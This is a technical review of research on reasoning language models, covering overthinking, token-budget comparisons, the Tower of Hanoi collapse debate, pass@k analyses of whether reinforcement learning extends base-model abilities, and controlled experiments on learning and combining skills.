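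*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives larger figures. It estimates accuracy at successive points in a trace by having the model answer repeatedly at each one. Across six models, 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after the most accurate point, and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points by the end. These losses are probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value. The method would find some decline even if accuracy stayed constant throughout a trace.

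### Comparing models at equal token budgets

Reasoning models write more than ordinary models, so a difference in scores mixes the effect of training with the effect of extra computation. To separate the two, researchers can give the ordinary model enough attempts to match the reasoning model's token count. If the reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens on a problem and the ordinary model writes 1,000, the ordinary model gets 20 attempts, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is right. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the ordinary model would solve the problem 88% of the time, although somebody would still have to pick out the correct answer. Researchers can also stop the reasoning model at a fixed number of tokens and make it answer immediately, but this puts a model trained to write at length at a disadvantage.

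*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The ordinary models were given extra attempts. On MATH-500, both kinds of model did about equally well for the same number of tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. Human contestants found the 2025 problems easier, so the wider gap might mean only that the models had seen fewer of those problems in training.

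To avoid this uncertainty, Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The other three involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river under restrictions on who may be together, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

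On the easiest versions, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On versions of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, both kinds scored close to zero. As the difficulty approached the level where their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they were mostly well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help them solve harder versions.

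### Disputes about the collapse

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. The most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

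Lawsen also argued that long solutions do not fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution some 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the limit cannot explain most of the failures, since models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Lawsen answers that models sometimes stop early to keep the output short, and he cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This surely happens, but it does not explain why, with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255.

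When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise. The result shows that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show whether they could carry it out.

The collapse may look sudden largely because small errors add up over many moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, as would a model that got each move right 99.3% of the time, independently of the others. At the same error rate, that model would solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from sampling, but a model without random sampling can still make mistakes. Accumulated errors do not explain the failures on the river puzzle, however, because its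 solution is so short. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of that puzzle are rare in training data.

Later models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle on a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply once the solution becomes long enough. This does not show a general limit on reasoning, because writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake is a different task from discovering the rules of a game or the idea of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse with an OpenAI reasoning model's solution of a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive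 puzzle games.

### Reasoning models that skip their thinking

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reasoning model depends on its long reasoning. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and filled in its thinking block with one sentence: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to writing a solution.

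On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, the model did about as well without thinking as with full thinking, using less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and programming, it did worse without thinking on a single attempt but caught up when given enough attempts. Ma and colleagues then gave both methods the same token budget by cutting the model off and forcing a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With around 3,500 tokens, it did better with thinking on a single attempt.

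The result at 700 tokens is weak evidence about the value of thinking, because the cut-off stops the model while it is still exploring the problem. A model trained to reason briefly might do much better with the same token limit.

A model can also reason in writing when the thinking block is skipped. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that answers produced in this mode can still contain step-by-step solutions. On LiveCodeBench, Ma and colleagues found that skipping the block barely reduced the number of tokens. Measuring what a model can do without written steps requires a test in which it must give the answer immediately.

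Turning thinking off does not recover the base model either. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as the distilled model but no special training in reasoning. The distilled model beat it by a wide margin on AIME and LiveCodeBench even without thinking, so distillation had also improved the solutions it wrote without a thinking block. The difference between its scores with thinking on and off therefore understates what the training added. In another model, that difference could overstate the effect if training had made the model worse at solving problems without a thinking block.

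## What base models can solve when given many attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, helps show whether a reasoning model solves new problems or only solves the same ones more often. On many mathematics and programming benchmarks, the reasoning model is far ahead with one attempt, but its base model catches up within tens or hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about how much the base model catches up by guessing, and about whether longer or broader training changes the result.

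### Computing pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, and 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Using c/n for p in the first formula would give 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

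When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve, which many of the arguments are about, is therefore often its noisiest part.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Model A solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Model B solves each with probability 0.05.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
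| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Model A is nine times as accurate as model B on a single attempt, but B is ahead from 14 attempts onwards. B overtakes A only because A never solves the second problem. If A solved it even 5% of the time, B could catch up but never overtake. So when a base model really overtakes its trained version, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems while raising it on others.

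### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, compared models before and after RLVR in three areas.

| Area | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
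| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics comparisons start from base models. One of the programming comparisons starts from an instruction-tuned model, and the other from a model already trained to reason. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. Both models in each comparison got the same prompt, without solved examples.

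The reasoning models solved more problems with a single attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its reasoning counterpart at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models trained to do well on AIME, led by up to nearly 30 points at k = 1 but also fell behind as k increased.

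Given many attempts, the starting models also solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

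Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement at k = 1 and barely lowered pass@256. The later steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. With five other reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the same problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and on MATH-500 all six algorithms ended slightly above the base model. These results fit a milder version of the paper's claim, that RLVR at first leaves the set of solvable problems about the same size and then shrinks it if training continues. They don't support the strongest version, that base models consistently come out ahead.

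Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model by measuring the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is one half. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so they were not unusual for the base model.

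This is weak evidence that the base model would have produced those solutions. The test used only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over every token. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% and fine-tuning 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the untrained model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. The training data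 still differed, however, because only the fine-tuned model had written solutions to imitate.

### Whether the late successes are guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct, and luck matters more as the number of attempts, k, grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

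Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On AIME, the base model solved seven such problems, and at least one solution was sound for five of the six that they could judge clearly. The trained model had a sound solution for four out of six. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, and the curves kept the same shape. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

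Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that guessing explains much of base models' success when given many attempts. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and another language model judges the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, the trained model, DAPO-32B, stayed ahead of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

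This measure depends on how well the judge catches errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the undamaged solutions, 92% of those with a number changed in the middle of the reasoning, and 71% of those with only the final answer changed to a wrong one. Two larger judges were better at rejecting wrong final answers but equally bad at noticing the changed number.

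The audit weakens Wen and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it. The damaged solutions came from newer Qwen3.5 models, and a base model's mistakes may be easier to spot than a single altered number. Wen and colleagues also read some of the base model's answers themselves and found flawed solutions. Taşaltı and colleagues found that the stricter measure lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Guessing probably accounts for some of the base models' late successes on AIME, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

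### Sampling settings

The curves also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. RLVR tends to make a model's output less varied, which limits what extra attempts can add. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that raising either setting improved their trained model's pass@k at large k. They recommend treating pass@k as an informative but incomplete measure of what a model can do.

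Yue and colleagues tried to correct for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still fell behind the base model. This may be because more randomness in individual tokens doesn't necessarily make the final answers more varied. Wu and colleagues measured both using entropy, which is higher when probabilities are more evenly spread. They sampled 32 answers per problem from a model trained with ProRL, a long reinforcement learning recipe. Compared with its starting model, its average next-token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66.

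The limit on answer length can affect scores even more. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised it to about 64,000 tokens for Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode, pass@64 on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. At the lower limit, most failures were answers that had been cut off.

### Tasks on which the curves do not cross

Most early studies used mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 training problems that also covers science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and questions about tables. They used it to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

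On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter curves crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter curves never crossed in the range tested. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rare in pretraining data, so the model has more to learn from reinforcement learning. Their transfer experiments fit this explanation. Training on other areas clearly improved mathematics, programming and science, but logic, program prediction and tables needed training examples from their own areas. The models also had to give their answers in a fixed format, so some of the gain on puzzles may come from learning the format.

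More recent work has found other exceptions. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not catch up, since base models in other studies often needed more.

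The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to GRPO that raised pass@k above the base model's in most settings, even at very large k. In one comparison, the resulting model solved every problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained version had solved, plus three more, though three problems are too few to show much on their own. Synthetic tasks provide stronger evidence. In one from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a trained model needed at most 16 attempts to reliably solve hard problems that the base model almost never solved in 1,024.

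### Whether longer training extends what a model can solve

ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to show that RLVR can go beyond the base model. As Cheng and colleagues summarize the claim, prolonged training can find strategies that the base model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling, especially in areas where the base model is weak. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the model had time to explore.

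ProRL training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was already a reasoning model. The second version of the model was trained for 3,000 steps on varied subjects. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. ProRL periodically replaces that reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, tested both ProRL versions and the starting model on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. If these differences were due to chance alone, the two numbers should have been about equal. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL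 version solved 83.3%.

The results on puzzles varied. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first version of the trained model scored 96% with one attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore did extend what the model could solve, as its paper claimed, but only on a few tasks, and the losses on other tasks were greater.

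Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, looked only for gains from training. They collected high-school competition problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave trained versions of those models the same number of attempts.

| Starting model | Further training | Problems it had failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 115 | 5.2% |
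| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, first version | 115 | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 115 | 9.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1 (reinforcement learning) | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Even the small gains from reinforcement learning may be overstated. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. It has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, which would put the problem on the list of unsolved problems, and then a 63% chance of solving it in the next 1,024 without any training. Ruling this out requires a second run of the starting model. The much larger gains from distillation are hard to explain this way, although those rows start from different models.

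Most developers have not tried anything like ProRL. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning in practice, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but noted that it had not tested ProRL's recipe and that 30 problems is a small sample.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

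A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) therefore divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is the change due to answering before the limit. Reliability is the change due to being right more often once an answer is finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. The subtraction matters because a model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves.

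Setting reach aside, a model's score is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. Suppose a model at first finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, Yang's method attributes (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points, to finishing and 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.06, or 6 points, to reliability.

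Yang applied the method to 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this was due to the token limit. On problems where the trained models had the advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when Yang gave them 64,000 tokens.

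For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers at the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while the share of answers finished barely changed. For the other four, including the second ProRL version, most of the average gain still came from finishing more answers.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In most of them, the starting model solved the problem too when given more attempts. Others were due to luck or the form of the answer. Five cases (3.5%) remained, two of them from ProRL.

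The strict definition of reach helps keep the number low. If the starting model never solved a problem but left even one of its eight attempts unfinished, Yang counts a later success as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain in most of the models and about a third in those that often ran out of tokens. Counting them as unsolved by the starting model would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points but leave nearly all the others below 2. The reliability number, by contrast, is inflated partly by answer format and grading, which explained 12 of the differences in a sample of 40 problems on which the trained model did better.

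All 20 models started from thinking bases, most of them distilled, so Yang's percentages don't describe reinforcement learning that starts from an ordinary base model, as R1-Zero's did. Yang included one such pair for contrast, Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. In that pair, training made the answers longer, and the share finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Under a short token limit, reinforcement learning can raise a thinking base's score by teaching it to stop sooner, whereas an ordinary base model first has to learn to write at length.

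### What pass@k measures

Pass@k measures whether a model produces a correct solution within a chosen number of attempts, k, under particular settings. Yue and colleagues note that even a program that printed random tokens would eventually print a correct solution, so the claim that a base model "can" solve a problem means little without a value of k.

Sampling many answers also helps only if the correct one can be identified. A proof checker or a set of tests can do this, but a user who asks a question once may have no way to check the reply. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 50% would leave pass@10,000 almost unchanged but would make a useless model useful. Yang lists power sampling, which draws better answers from a base model without training it, among the alternatives to reinforcement learning that achieve much of the same gain.

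A low pass@k doesn't show that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, either. Yang used language models to compare right and wrong answers to the same physics problems and identify the step that made the difference. The comparisons found such a step in 26 cases, and in all 26 the starting model had written it in its own answers. In 17 of them, the model's wrong answers stated the step but didn't carry it through. Pass@k counts these attempts as failures, the same as attempts by a model that had never learned the physics. Like the theorems on written steps, pass@k provides no information about a model's activations.

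## Training experiments that control what the model already knows

Developers seldom publish their pretraining data, so comparing released models with pass@k can't show whether a reasoning model has learned something new or whether its base model was already trained on thousands of similar problems. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. Some researchers therefore pretrain small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. Others train an existing model on an invented task that can't have been in its pretraining data. Researchers then know much better which skills the model had before reinforcement learning, but they are limited to artificial tasks and mostly small models.

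### Choosing what pretraining covers

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A program first specifies which quantities depend on which others, then turns that structure into a story, for example about zoo animals or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations.

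Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right, which mostly rules out lucky guesses.

| Operations in the test problem | Before reinforcement learning | Effect on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Nearly always solved within 128 attempts | None, whichever range the training used |
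| 11–14 | Sometimes solved within 128 attempts | Rises after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Almost never solved | Rises after training on 11–14 |

Training raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on the easiest problems, while on harder ones it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are ones the model usually fails but sometimes solves. The condition on training problems follows from how GRPO computes advantages.

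This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while most of the studies that found new abilities used invented tasks on which the starting model failed. Zhang and colleagues produced both results with one model by changing only the difficulty of the problems. But a lack of room for improvement explains only why pass@k might not rise, not why it fell in Yue and colleagues' study. Their 7-billion-parameter base model also still had room to improve on AIME 2024, yet training added no newly solved problems.

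In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the model knew about one type of story. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations for one type, but only two-operation problems for a second type. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second type made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve its harder problems. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. So the model needed pretraining examples of the simplest steps in the second type of story, but not of long solutions in that type.

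Mid-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, may also account for some of the improvement on hard problems. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. For problems of 11–14 operations, it was best to use most of the computation on mid-training, while for problems of 15–20 it was best to use most of it on reinforcement learning.

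### Learning a puzzle that the model never solved

A harder test starts from a task on which the model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots, each carrying a strip of colored tape. One kind of machine removes the first color and sends the robot along a path that depends on that color, and another adds a color to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

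The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures in a row, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Training then went as follows:

1. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, because every attempt failed.
2. Sun and colleagues switched to partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
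3. From that partly trained model, they went back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
4. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking". This is the clearest case so far of RLVR producing an ability that heavy sampling did not reveal. It is still consistent with the argument that RLVR cannot reinforce what the model never samples. The pass-or-fail reward failed at first, as expected under that argument, and partial credit worked because it can score some programs higher than others even when all of them are wrong.

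The starting model was also instruction-tuned, not a base model, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can add after earlier post-training. The model may already have known the idea behind the new language, because a factory that recognizes a pattern works much like a finite automaton, a standard topic in computer science.

On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. They compared two kinds of practice that were about equally difficult. Practice on matching other color patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, but practice on puzzles that treat the colors as binary digits did not.

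Another experiment used programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, the model wrote correct programs for 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still scored close to zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball bounces in a repeating pattern.

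### Combining two known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to compute f(g(x)) when it can already apply f and g separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions. The model produced worked solutions while it could see the definitions, then learned to reproduce the correct solutions without them. In the second stage, it practiced with only the names. The researchers then tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of the second stage.

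| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On mathematics benchmarks, the lead usually shrinks as the number of attempts increases.

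The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised its score to about 20%, and training that included pairs raised it to 35%, although neither used Countdown problems. A model that practiced pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

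Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill, but it may have partly restored an old one. Llama must have seen a lot of ordinary code in which one function is applied to the result of another. Yet after the first stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely. That stage consisted of about 116,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning would then have undone a habit created by the experiment, which would still be useful but would be weaker evidence of a new ability.

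Studies with other designs support the broader conclusion. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so its full training history was known. After reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training on correct answers to imitate helped at first, but progress then stalled. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested whether models trained on Countdown learn only to write longer solutions, and found that the models also succeeded with arrangements of operations absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced calculations earlier than long, one-sided ones, some of which remained unreliable.

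### Why knowing the parts is often not enough

In other experiments, models did not learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases could not solve problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. A model that practices only single skills never encounters the situations that arise inside a longer problem, where it must pass a result from one skill to another or choose among several possible next steps. OMEGA's training had no combined problems, so its result agrees with the first row of Yuan and colleagues' table.

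*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) presents a more direct conflict. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forward through the operations or backward from the end, and the researchers controlled which method the solutions used. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with more steps.

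| Method in the worked solutions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned within about 40 steps to choose the right one for each kind of problem. The other two never learned the method they lacked. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several problems together, reinforcement learning helped only if the worked solutions already included chains of two problems.

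Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results, but the difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combination, which their model already solved occasionally, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on chains of three to five parts. A model that has never chained two parts may almost never solve such a problem, and would then get no reward to learn from.

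Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to predict such outcomes from two measurements taken before reinforcement learning: how often the model solves the whole problem over many attempts, and how reliably it carries out each component skill when told exactly what to do. If both are high, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make existing solutions more frequent. If the model has the component skills but rarely solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning might teach it to combine them, provided it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks the component skills too, it probably needs other training first.

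Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same 150 updates of GRPO on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after GRPO.

| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
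|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 17.2% | 23.4% | 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% | 47.6% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 45.2% | 97.9% | 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 98.8% | 98.9% | 86.8% |

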